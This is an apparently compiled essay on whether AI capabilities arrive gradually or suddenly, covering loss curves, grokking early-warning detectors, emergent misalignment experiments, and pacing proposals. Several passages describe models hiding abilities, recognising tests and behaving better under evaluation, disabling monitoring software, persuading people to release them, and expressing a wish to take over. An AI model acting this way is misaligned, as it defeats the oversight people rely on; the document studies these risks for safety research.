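The models o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but was much less capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

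The loss can also make a model look less capable than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and −ln 0 is infinite, so its loss is infinite.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, looked for acceleration in four measures of ability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure and checked how well each curve predicted later models' results. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

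Epoch AI's index is less vulnerable to the scoring problem than a single test, because it estimates an underlying ability from many questions of different difficulty. In the mathematics index, for example, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, the chance rises from 2% to 98% as θ goes from four units below b to four above. Steady growth in θ thus produces an S-shaped score on any one question, and the index works backwards from such scores to θ. The result still depends on the assumption that ability and success are related in this way.

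Epoch AI can't isolate the cause because several things changed at about the same time as reasoning models appeared. Developers used more reinforcement learning, and models used more computation for each answer. Other accelerating curves also fitted some of the measures well.

The one-off gain also came in more than one step. In Epoch AI's list of scores, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o has 128.9, o1-preview (September) has 135.2, and o1 (December) has 142.3. If OpenAI had not released o1-preview, the list would show a single jump of about 13 points. The uncertainty ranges for GPT-4o and o1-preview overlap, so the size of the first step is hard to measure exactly.

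### Is there a general core in these data?

Reasoning models offer some support for a general core. If reinforcement learning connected parts that pretraining had already built, ability would jump without a change in pretraining loss, as happened between GPT-4o and o3. Raschka similarly describes pretraining as supplying knowledge and post-training as giving the model access to it.

A general core should improve performance in every field that needs reasoning, but the evidence for acceleration comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on Epoch AI's fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, did not accelerate. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML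 data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

The dates also suggest that training methods mattered more than any threshold in general ability. In comments added in late 2026 to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist observes that the 2024 acceleration was confined to OpenAI. Anthropic's models accelerated in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. METR estimates this second factor at 1.9 and considers AI help with research a likely contributor. nostalgebraist suspects the cause was instead large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

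OpenAI's best model scored about 129 on Epoch AI's index just before the company's progress accelerated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146 just before Anthropic's did. If a core formed whenever a model became capable enough, one would expect the two companies to speed up at similar scores. This test is rough because the index mixes reasoning with knowledge and coding practice, and two models with equal scores could differ in how close they were to having a core.

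Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The history of language models supports him. A commenter in *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* makes the same complaint about an older test that measures loss in bits per character. A score of 0.80 doesn't explain why a model at that level is useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless. Even Pachocki, who expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, can't name them.

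The remark is a good reason not to be reassured by a smooth loss curve, which can also hide breakthroughs in particular skills. It doesn't favour a general core over many separate circuits, because forecasters would fail in either case. To predict when a model will start to prove theorems, they would need to know which steps a proof requires, how reliable the model is at each, and how that reliability changes with the loss, but nobody had measured these things in advance.

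### What checkpoints could settle

The published curves have one point per model, but each run must have passed through much of the range between those points. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss started far above GPT-4's final 0.91 and ended at 0.76. Suppose that its loss followed the curve 0.60 + 0.16·(t/T)^(−0.1), where t is the time since training began and T is the length of the run. The loss would then have reached 0.80 after 11% of the run and taken the rest of the run to fall to 0.76. The curve is invented, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, but it shows how an apparent leap between two published models could correspond to months of gradual change within one run.

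OpenAI could check this by testing perhaps 200 checkpoints from the run, with extra ones between 0.80 and 0.76. Every checkpoint would need the same short post-training, since a pretrained model often performs below its ability without it. Developers also usually make the training steps smaller near the end of a run, which lowers the loss, so each checkpoint would need a similar final phase.

Researchers would test each copy on unfamiliar problems from mathematics and unrelated fields. They would record how often it solves the problems over many attempts, and how much probability it gives to each step of correct solutions it has never seen. If the probabilities rose steadily while complete solutions appeared only near the end, the sudden increase in proofs was mostly an effect of scoring. As with repeated training runs, a jump in all the fields at once would suggest a general core, while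 jumps at different times would suggest separate circuits.

The same checkpoints would show how well loss predicts ability from one run to another. A checkpoint saved when Astra's loss passed 0.91 should perform about as well as GPT-4 if loss determines performance, and differently if the newer data and methods taught it other things at the same loss. Reinforcement learning would need its own series of checkpoints, because most of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came during that stage. Researchers already have checkpoints from open models such as Pythia and OLMo-3, but these models are far weaker than Astra. Developers routinely save checkpoints of their largest runs in case a machine fails, so the main cost of the experiment would be testing them.

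## Whether hidden progress gives interpretability an early warning

Researchers have often found that a network changes internally before its behaviour does, as in sparse parity and modular addition. If something similar happens before a model becomes misaligned, developers could in principle notice it and stop training. Several signals precede known events in small networks, but few would work as an alarm when nobody knows what change to look for.

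### What a warning needs

A useful warning signal has to change before the behaviour does. Researchers also have to choose the rule for raising the alarm in advance, because someone who already knows when the behaviour changed can nearly always find some measurement that changed earlier. The alarm must stay silent in most runs where the behaviour doesn't change. The lead time (the training time between the signal and the behaviour) has to be long enough for someone to examine the model and respond.

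A long lead time helps only if developers measure the signal during it. Suppose a signal appears 600 steps before a jump and stays visible. Developers who measure every 500 steps will always catch it at least 100 steps before the jump. If they measure every 2,000 steps, they have only a 30% chance of catching it in time. If they also need 300 steps to respond, they have to measure at least every 300 steps to guarantee enough time.

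Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, 87% of uneventful runs with 200 checks will have at least one false alarm. Even an alarm that responded only to real internal changes could mostly flag harmless ones in a language model. If a run contained 1,000 abrupt gains, such as learning where commas go, and only one mattered for safety, 99.9% of the alarms would be for harmless changes.

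### Knowing the mechanism in advance

The progress measures that Nanda and colleagues built for modular addition came too late to warn anyone about the first network, but they are more useful for later runs. Someone who knows that these networks add by rotation can look for rotation from the start of training. The frequencies vary from run to run, but for modulus 113 there are only 56 possible frequencies to check.

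Other measures, such as the distance that weights move in sparse parity and the local learning coefficient, require no such knowledge but don't identify what is changing. For example, in *Feature Lottery?* (2026), researchers switched an image model to very small training batches. Within 25 batches, an internal signal distinguished it from a normally trained model, while the difference in loss was still within the noise. But this early change predicted an improvement in the model, so a developer couldn't have told from the signal whether to worry. The experiment used only one random seed.

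### Curvature as a detector for grokking

Grokking is a convenient test for detectors, because the jump is large and researchers can produce it repeatedly. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses a signal based on how much the order of training batches matters. A program takes one step on batch A and then one on batch B, returns to the starting point, and takes the steps in the opposite order. If the gradients do not change from place to place, both orders lead to the same weights. On a curved loss surface they usually don't. The commutator defect is the distance between the two end points, scaled by the lengths of the steps:

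D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖),

where g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches and η is the step size.

For example, suppose a single weight w starts at 0.5 and the step size is 0.1. The loss is ½w² on batch A and (w − 1)² on batch B. Training on A and then B moves the weight to 0.45 and then 0.56. Training on B and then A moves it to 0.60 and then 0.54. The end points differ by 0.02. From the starting weight, A alone moves it by 0.05 and B alone by 0.10, so D is 0.02/(0.05 × 0.10) = 4. Xu's alarm goes off when D exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level.

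In Xu's earlier experiments on six modular operations, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before the networks generalised. Xu then tested transformers with up to 1.5 million weights on two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the other task, it computes the nesting depth at each position in a string of brackets. The alarm came before generalisation in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that generalised and in at least 14 of 15 bracket runs. The remaining SCAN run generalised without any alarm. Lead times ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps.

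The longest lead times are less impressive than they look. The lead of 112,000 steps came from a very slow run in which the alarm went off at step 3,000. In three bracket runs that differed only in their random seed, the alarm went off at step 200 each time, but the networks generalised at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500, so the alarm's timing did not indicate when they would generalise.

Xu also fitted a power law in which lead time grows more than proportionally with the time a run takes to generalise, with an exponent of 1.18 for SCAN. An alarm that always went off at step 1,000 would produce nearly the same law. A run that generalised at step 2,000 would have a lead of 1,000 steps, and one that generalised at step 100,000 would have a lead of 99,000. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 1.17.

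False alarms are a bigger problem. In modular arithmetic, curvature also grew 30- to 50-fold in comparison runs that never generalised. That exceeds the rule's tenfold threshold, so the floor of 20 would have prevented a false alarm only if D had started below about 0.5.

To test whether the signal is related to the cause of grokking, Xu also increased the defect in some runs, and in others removed or penalised the part of the gradient that points away from the main directions of training.

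| Change | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large one-off increase in D | No effect | Never generalises | About 50% faster |
| Repeated small increases | No effect | Faster | About 40% faster |
| Remove part of the gradient | Never generalises | Slower | About 50% slower |
| Penalise part of the gradient | Never generalises | Never generalises | Slower |

The results in the lower two rows are consistent across tasks, but removing part of the gradient could slow almost any kind of learning. The upper two rows better test whether curvature drives generalisation, and their results differ across tasks.

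### Detectors based on internal activity

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measures how well a network's internal activity separates questions with different correct answers. For each answer, Golwala averages the activity in the second-to-last layer over unseen questions with that answer. The measure, also called ILDR, is the mean squared distance between these averages, divided by the mean squared distance of individual questions from the average for their own answer. The warning triggers when ILDR reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose this threshold using one run and then kept it fixed, which makes the test fairer than if the threshold had been chosen afterwards.

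In eight runs of multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before the network reached 95% accuracy on unseen questions, with an average lead of 950 steps. Part of this lead is due to the high threshold of 95%. In five further runs, Golwala measured accuracy 200 steps after the alarm and found 7% in one run, 32–37% in three and 99% in another. Guessing would give about 1%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown a change soon after the alarm.

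The method also works only when generalisation is slow. When Golwala trained on 40% of the table instead of 30%, the alarm came 500 steps after generalisation, and at 50% the two coincided. All the untreated runs generalised, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

When Golwala cut weight decay to a tenth at the alarm, networks generalised at about step 16,300 on average instead of 5,600. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept two of three networks from generalising within 20,000 steps. These changes would probably also delay grokking if made at other times, so the results show that the alarm came early enough to act on, but not that ILDR tracks the cause of grokking.

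Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how many directions the network's activity uses. They split the variation in activity between examples into d independent directions and calculate the share p_k of the variation along each. The normalised spectral entropy is

H = −(Σ p_k ln p_k) / ln d.

H is 1 when the activity varies equally in all directions and 0 when it varies in only one. With 128 directions, an H of 0.78 is equivalent to about 44 equally used directions, and an H of 0.609 to about 19.

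In ten runs of addition modulo 97, H began near 0.78 and had fallen to an average of 0.609 when the networks generalised. This average can't serve as a warning, although the paper presents it as a critical threshold, because H was measured when they generalised, not before. The values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so the run with the highest value generalised before H had fallen to 0.609.

The paper's average lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which requires a drop of more than 0.05 within five measurements. This drop came before generalisation in all ten addition runs, but in only five of ten runs on a task that combines permutations. The rule also isn't specific to grokking. In a simpler network without attention, H fell from 0.76 to 0.15, yet after 80,000 steps the network still got almost every unseen question wrong.

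Truong and colleagues also tried to use the current value of H to forecast when a network would generalise. Their forecasts have a 95% margin of about 6,000 steps either way, which is wide when the average run takes 14,360 steps. In another test, they kept H high by mixing a little of one example's activity into another's at every step. Networks then generalised about 5,000 steps later, though Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the mixing may have disrupted training in other ways.

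### Examples that start to move together

A more general method looks for a new mechanism by its effect on many examples at once. In *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Hennick and Corlouer record the loss on a fixed set of examples over a short stretch of training and calculate how the losses vary together. Suppose the losses on four examples each have a variance of 1. If they fluctuate independently, the four eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are all 1, and the variance of those eigenvalues is 0. If they rise and fall together by the same amounts, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and their variance is 3. The variance of the eigenvalues should therefore rise when the network starts to learn something that several examples share.

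The signal rose ahead of known transitions in deep linear networks, grokking, induction heads and emergent misalignment. But it can detect only changes that affect the chosen examples. For instance, a circuit for deception could form without affecting the measurement if none of the examples calls for deception.

Some transitions may also be impossible to predict with anything of this kind. A magnet's fluctuations grow as it warms towards the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, so there is some warning of the change. But supercooled water can stay liquid with little outward sign of change until the first ice crystal forms, and then freeze quickly. If a network moves from one solution to another the way supercooled water freezes, growing fluctuations won't warn developers.

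### Does a smooth curve mean smooth change?

Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, two AI safety researchers, proposed a simpler warning in the post *We may be able to see sharp left turns coming*. On some tests, accuracy jumps as models get larger, even though the probability they assign to the right answer rises smoothly. Developers who tracked that probability might be able to predict the jump in accuracy.

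In the comments, Christiano called the smooth graphs good evidence that the models were changing smoothly and that the abruptness came from the way the tests measured behaviour. The writer Gwern Branwen disagreed, arguing that when one measure rises smoothly and another jumps, there is no reason to assume that the smooth one reflects what is happening inside the model. When induction heads form, for example, the internals change abruptly but the overall loss hardly shows it.

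Christiano replied that an average over many tasks can easily hide an event that affects only a few of them. But in the cases Perez and Nanda discussed, both measures came from the same questions, so he thought one underlying change probably explained both. He allowed that this change might be the sum of many tiny jumps. He also said that hidden progress in tasks like parity can be hard to find without knowing where to look, and may not always exist. To test whether such jumps are predictable, he suggested that someone who had not seen a large model's results try to predict them from smaller models.

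The POLCA experiments support Gwern's point about the overall loss, while the sparse parity and modular addition results fit Christiano's expectation of gradual change underneath. A smooth average loss is therefore little evidence that individual abilities are changing gradually, but a smooth rise in the probability of correct answers on a particular task is fairly good evidence that the ability to do that task is changing gradually.

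This leaves abilities for which nobody has a list of correct answers. Another commenter asked what developers should track if they are worried that a model will suddenly be able to conceal its capabilities or hack chip firmware. Someone replied that they could look for harmful behaviours that become more likely as models get larger and then start to become less likely, since the larger models may be hiding them. But successful safety training would produce the same pattern, so developers would still need other evidence to tell the two apart.

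### Sudden shifts in alignment

The closest experimental parallel to a sharp change in alignment is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it misaligned much more broadly. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. When asked unrelated questions, the model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a desire to take over the world.

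Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with a very small change to the model, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. In the simplest version, rank 1, the addition to a weight matrix responds to one pattern of activity and produces one other pattern. Within a narrow window of training steps, the additions learned a direction that produces misaligned answers. The change in the weights was therefore fairly sudden, and the researchers also found a sharp transition in behaviour.

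In fine-tuning runs by Arnold and Lörch (2025), the size of the gradient peaked well before the behaviour changed, which they interpret as an early warning. When they divided the change in behaviour into parts, alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total and deteriorated last, after the largest changes in style and persona. A developer who saw only the gradient peak therefore could not tell whether a change in tone or in alignment was coming.

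A replication failed to find a reliable signal. Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) trained a 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, then on good advice, then on risky advice again. Following Turner and colleagues, they measured how sharply the weights' path turned at each step. The measure spiked once, about 200 steps into the first phase, but the spike did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases it rose and fell irregularly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient showed no reliable spike either.

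They also found that an apparent change in alignment can depend on something as trivial as answer length. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, and further training on bad advice no longer misaligned it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. Detectors therefore need to be tested on harmless fine-tuning that changes style as much as the harmful fine-tuning does. In May 2026, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* still listed tracking internal and behavioural changes together, with matched harmless runs for comparison, as future work.

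A signal aimed at misalignment should do better than one that responds to any change. Fierro and Roger (2025) compared the weight changes during fine-tuning with a direction already associated with misalignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this can detect emergent misalignment during training without asking the model any questions, but the evidence covers only models with 7 billion weights. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that an internal "toxic persona" feature became more active when as little as 5% of the training data was incorrect. That result comes from comparing models trained on different mixtures of data, so it doesn't show that the feature becomes more active before the behaviour appears within a single run.

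Ordinary behavioural tests also detected emergent misalignment in time in many cases. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and tested them at checkpoints during the 40-step runs. Only two became consistently misaligned, both with more than 200 billion weights. Across the seven runs in which any model became misaligned, the model had already learned 93% of the coding task on average by the last checkpoint without detectable misalignment. In one run of the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint came at step 8, and a developer could have stopped there with little loss in coding performance.

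Sampling can miss rare dangerous answers. The researchers sampled 720 answers at each checkpoint, so if a model gave a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, they would have a 49% chance of seeing none. The method also relies on the model behaving in tests as it would elsewhere.

### From small networks to the largest models

That assumption fails if a model can recognise a test and behaves better because of it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* discusses Anthropic's work on it in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose a model suspects a test in 480 of 500 cases and behaves well in all of them. If it has a 5% chance of misbehaving in each of the other 20, there is still a 36% chance that all 500 look fine. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert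 interviews to examine how oversight could weaken as AI systems become more capable.

Internal measurements could help because a model might change internally while its test results stay the same. But researchers do not understand large models nearly as well as they understand modular addition. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how one interpretability team has turned to practical safety problems that it can test on today's models.

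Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into text, and reports that its techniques make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Such tools could complement the grokking detectors, which register a change but can't identify it. Developers could use detectors that take little compute to choose which checkpoints to examine, then use the translation tools to find out what had changed.

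The grokking finding that a mechanism can grow before it affects behaviour probably carries over to large models, because it follows from how gradient descent strengthens several parts together. The particular thresholds and lead times probably don't carry over, since the average entropy at generalisation moved from 0.609 to 0.655 even between two small tasks. Each network also had only one task to learn and one jump to make, and the researchers knew what the jump would be. Xu's *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) tracked a related measure of weight movement in a 124-million-weight language model. The measure shifted when the loss reached a plateau, so it gave no clear lead over the loss.

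Early warning of misalignment is most likely to work for a kind that researchers have already produced and studied in one model and can look for in the next. A fair test would fix the signal and the alarm threshold on the first model, then apply them to new training runs of a larger one. Half of those runs should use harmless data that changes the model's style as much as the data that causes misalignment, and the people monitoring for the alarm should not know which runs use which data.

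## What gradual and sudden acquisition each mean for catching misalignment

An early warning is useful only if developers can still act on it. Their options depend partly on how the model acquires a dangerous ability and how capable it already is by then.

### Four ways for an ability to arrive

Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days, and along the way the model learns to disable the software that monitors it. The developers test for this ability every five days, with 200 attempts per test.

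If the ability grows gradually in both the weights and behaviour, the success rate might be 1% on day 30, 5% on day 50 and 60% on day 100. The developers have an 87% chance of seeing at least one success on day 30, with most of the run still to come. If they see one, they can stop training, look for the data or rewards responsible, and resume from an earlier checkpoint. They can also compare checkpoints as the ability grows.

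If the mechanism grows gradually but the behaviour jumps, the same test might show nothing until day 80 and then 60% on day 85. Measuring the model's internals could have given weeks of warning, but only if somebody knew what to measure. Otherwise, the developers find out on day 85. They can still keep the model away from staff and customers, and they can use their saved checkpoints to study how the mechanism grew and build a detector for the next run.

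If the mechanism itself forms within a few hours on day 81, the test results look the same, but the earlier checkpoints show no growing mechanism. The developers could restart from day 80, save the weights every few minutes and try to watch it form. But the original model has the ability for four days before anyone tests it, so whatever confines the model must have been in place from the start.

In the fourth case, the ability grows gradually within each run, but the company's last published model succeeded 2% of the time and the new one succeeds 60%. The developers see the warning and have the same options as with any gradual change, but they work for a company with a commercial interest in continuing. Customers, regulators and outside researchers see only a jump on release day, by which time staff may have been using the model for months.

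### The case for trial and error

Gradual acquisition lets developers correct mistakes while they are small. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's answers is harmful, the rate doubles every month, and developers check 2,000 answers a month. They have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful answer by the fourth month, when the rate is still below one in 1,000. They can then try a remedy and find out within months whether it works. If the rate had instead jumped from zero to 10% between two tests, they would have had no evidence of the problem until a tenth of the model's answers were harmful.

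This argument assumes that weak and strong systems fail in similar ways. Ruthenis disputes this in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. He argues that while a new core is weak and older specialised mechanisms still dominate, developers who experiment on the system mostly learn about those mechanisms.

For example, suppose the core makes 2% of the decisions, and each decision is equally likely to be misaligned whichever part of the system makes it. A safety method that corrects only the specialised mechanisms removes 98% of the misaligned decisions and looks almost completely successful. Once the core makes 60% of the decisions, the same method removes only 40% of the misaligned ones. Interpretability tools could fail similarly, because a tool that looks for known deception circuits may miss new forms of deception that the core produces.

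This objection is more serious the faster the core takes over. If its share rises from 2% to 5%, 10% and 20% over a year, the method's success rate falls from 98% to 95%, 90% and 80%. Developers could see that the method was missing something and that the problem was growing. If the core takes over within a few training steps, as Ruthenis thinks possible, they don't get to see a gradual decline. So a core that forms suddenly but gains influence slowly still leaves room for trial and error.

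Another reply starts from cfoster0's suggestion that AI crossed a low threshold for generality long ago. On that view, the changes since then have been continuous, and developers already have practice supervising them.

Recent results give this reply some support. In 2023, Ruthenis took the lack of scientific breakthroughs as some evidence that language models had no core, but these models have since solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. Either they have a core, and developers are already learning from systems that have one, or a system can make discoveries without a core. Ruthenis could answer that these models are in the weak stage he warned about.

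He does see one way for developers to use that stage, which is to run a detector for the core throughout training, stop as soon as it detects it, and experiment on the weak system. He warns that the necessary tools don't exist, that frequent pauses would make training slower and more expensive, and that even the weak system might be as dangerous as a digital copy of a human genius.

### Models that hide and institutions that lag

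Trial and error also works only if developers can see the failures. A model that learns gradually might still hide an ability, or it might have harmful aims and wait for a chance to act on them.

Misalignment is easier to catch if the model learns to hide it gradually, since its first attempts should be clumsy. But the period when it is easy to catch may be short. Suppose a model has to conceal something on 100 separate occasions. If each attempt has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is 0.003%. That chance rises to 37% if each attempt works 99% of the time, and to 90% if each works 99.9% of the time. A steady improvement in concealment therefore takes the model from almost certain detection to probable success. Training can make this worse, because penalising only the lies that developers catch can favour lies that are harder to catch. The obvious response is to measure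 the model's internal activity, but such measurements are not yet reliable.

Even a gradual change can be too fast for institutions. A mechanism that takes 30 days to form is gradual to the engineers watching it, but few legislatures could respond in that time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down. Governments could also agree in advance what a company must do when a measurement crosses a threshold, so that nobody has to draft a rule during the emergency.

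Such rules require outsiders to have the measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four outside organisations work on site to evaluate alignment and monitoring.

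METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, although they could freely share their main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Outside assessors can therefore help others learn more of what a company knows, but the public, a government or a rival company may still see only the conclusions.

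### How capable the model is when alignment first fails

How fast a transition happens may matter less than how capable the model is when it happens. Some writers on AI risk distinguish three scenarios by how capable models are when their abilities first outpace their alignment.

In the most forgiving scenario, models become misaligned while they are still weak. They deceive people or pursue the wrong aims but can't do much damage, so researchers can study many failures and test remedies. Even an abrupt transition would then be useful to study. In another hopeful scenario, alignment holds until models are much better than people at research. They could then help solve the remaining problems before their own alignment fails.

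The most dangerous scenario is a transition near human ability, when models are already too dangerous to experiment on freely but not yet good enough to do alignment research for us. Such a model might be unable to discover anything new but able to plan the production of a known pathogen. A gradual transition at this level could be worse than a sudden one in a weak model.

Researchers can try to make failures appear earlier by putting weak models in situations that encourage those failures. The emergent misalignment experiments do something similar by training models on insecure code or bad advice. One proposal is to study stronger models inside sealed simulations. Sceptics reply that a model trained on internet text might persuade or bribe someone to let it out.

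Today's models don't fit neatly into any one scenario, because the same model can be strong in one field and weak in another. Some models now solve open mathematical problems, so the most forgiving scenario, in which models are weak in every respect, no longer fully applies. That skill could make them useful for alignment research, but only if people can check the results. People can verify a theorem with a proof checker, but they have no equivalent tool for verifying that a model is safe.

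### What current measures would catch

Developers already use or have proposed several measures, but each suits some of the four cases better than others.

| Measure | Gradual throughout | Sudden in behaviour only | Sudden in weights and behaviour | Sudden between releases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests during training | Early warning | Early warning only from internal or graded measures | Detection after the jump | Warning for staff |
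| Review before staff use | Second check | First check if tests missed it | First check if tests missed it | Warning for staff |
| Wait before research use | More time to study | More time to study | More time to study | Strongest effect on pace |
| Limit on loss | Slower progress | Might not register | Might not register | Smaller jumps until lifted |

In 2023, the UK government advised companies to evaluate their models because new capabilities and risks can appear during development. *Responsible capability scaling*, which reproduces this guidance, recommends testing them during and after both training and fine-tuning, and again after release.

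Some safety rules depend on capability tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability. Tests can show a model approaching that level if the ability develops gradually, but an ability that appears suddenly can pass it between two tests. Developers can also study what the training rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. In principle, this could identify the cause of a misaligned trait while the trait is still rare.

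Reviews before internal use don't require anyone to have predicted the change. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. The company requires a review before a model moves to the next stage, and it keeps models in closed environments during research. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that models are trained offline and that training stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. It also says staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

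These confinement measures are the most useful against an ability that forms without warning, because they work even if nobody knows what has changed. The 35-second stop helps only once someone or something has noticed a problem. A review comes too late if the model causes harm during training, and it can pass a model that behaves well only while under review. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, saying that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would add a check at a stage where right-or-wrong rewards can produce sudden gains.

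### A wait before the next model

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to help improve future models. Anthropic has voluntarily begun with a 14-day wait. The wait gives developers time to examine a finished model, whether it acquired its abilities gradually or suddenly, but it doesn't help with harm during training. It also restricts only the model's use in AI development, so customers could have the model in the meantime.

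In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is modest because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. By the same reasoning, the wait would slow progress most when a new model is far ahead of the previous one, which is also when the extra time is most valuable.

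Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the same group's modelling and calls the proposal helpful but too short. He estimates that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks, while research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is harsher about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares the plan to slowing a car slightly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

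### Shared limits on loss

Pachocki proposes that companies agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not train models below a given loss until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. Companies could apply such a limit without a list of dangerous abilities or a detector for the core. If new abilities tend to appear as loss falls, keeping loss above the limit should delay even those that nobody has predicted.

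But an average loss can hide the arrival of a particular ability, and it doesn't cover reinforcement learning. Lorica explains that Kaplan objects partly because a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and partly because companies could use the time to find better training methods.

The AI Futures Project makes similar criticisms. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough that later training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. Companies could also manipulate the measurement, so it would need a competent auditor. And if research continued while the limit held, unused improvements would pile up, so lifting a limit meant to slow progress could produce a sudden jump between releases. If those improvements would lower the achievable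 loss by 0.01 a month, lifting the limit after six months could allow a fall of 0.06 in one model, more than the fall from 0.80 to 0.76 over which OpenAI's models began solving open problems.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because even a temporary delay gives people more time and companies could relax the limit gradually. They would prefer to restrict research on better pretraining methods too. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) work on another option, a cap on the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. It could cover reinforcement learning and research experiments as well as pretraining, though companies could still accumulate unused computing power.

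*Foom & Doom 1* predicts that a new and far more efficient kind of AI, based on a fairly simple core, will appear suddenly. Neither a limit on next-token loss nor a cap on computing power would work well in this scenario. The first might not apply to such a system at all, and the second would have to be very low to stop it. Regulators also might not know which company or research group to watch.
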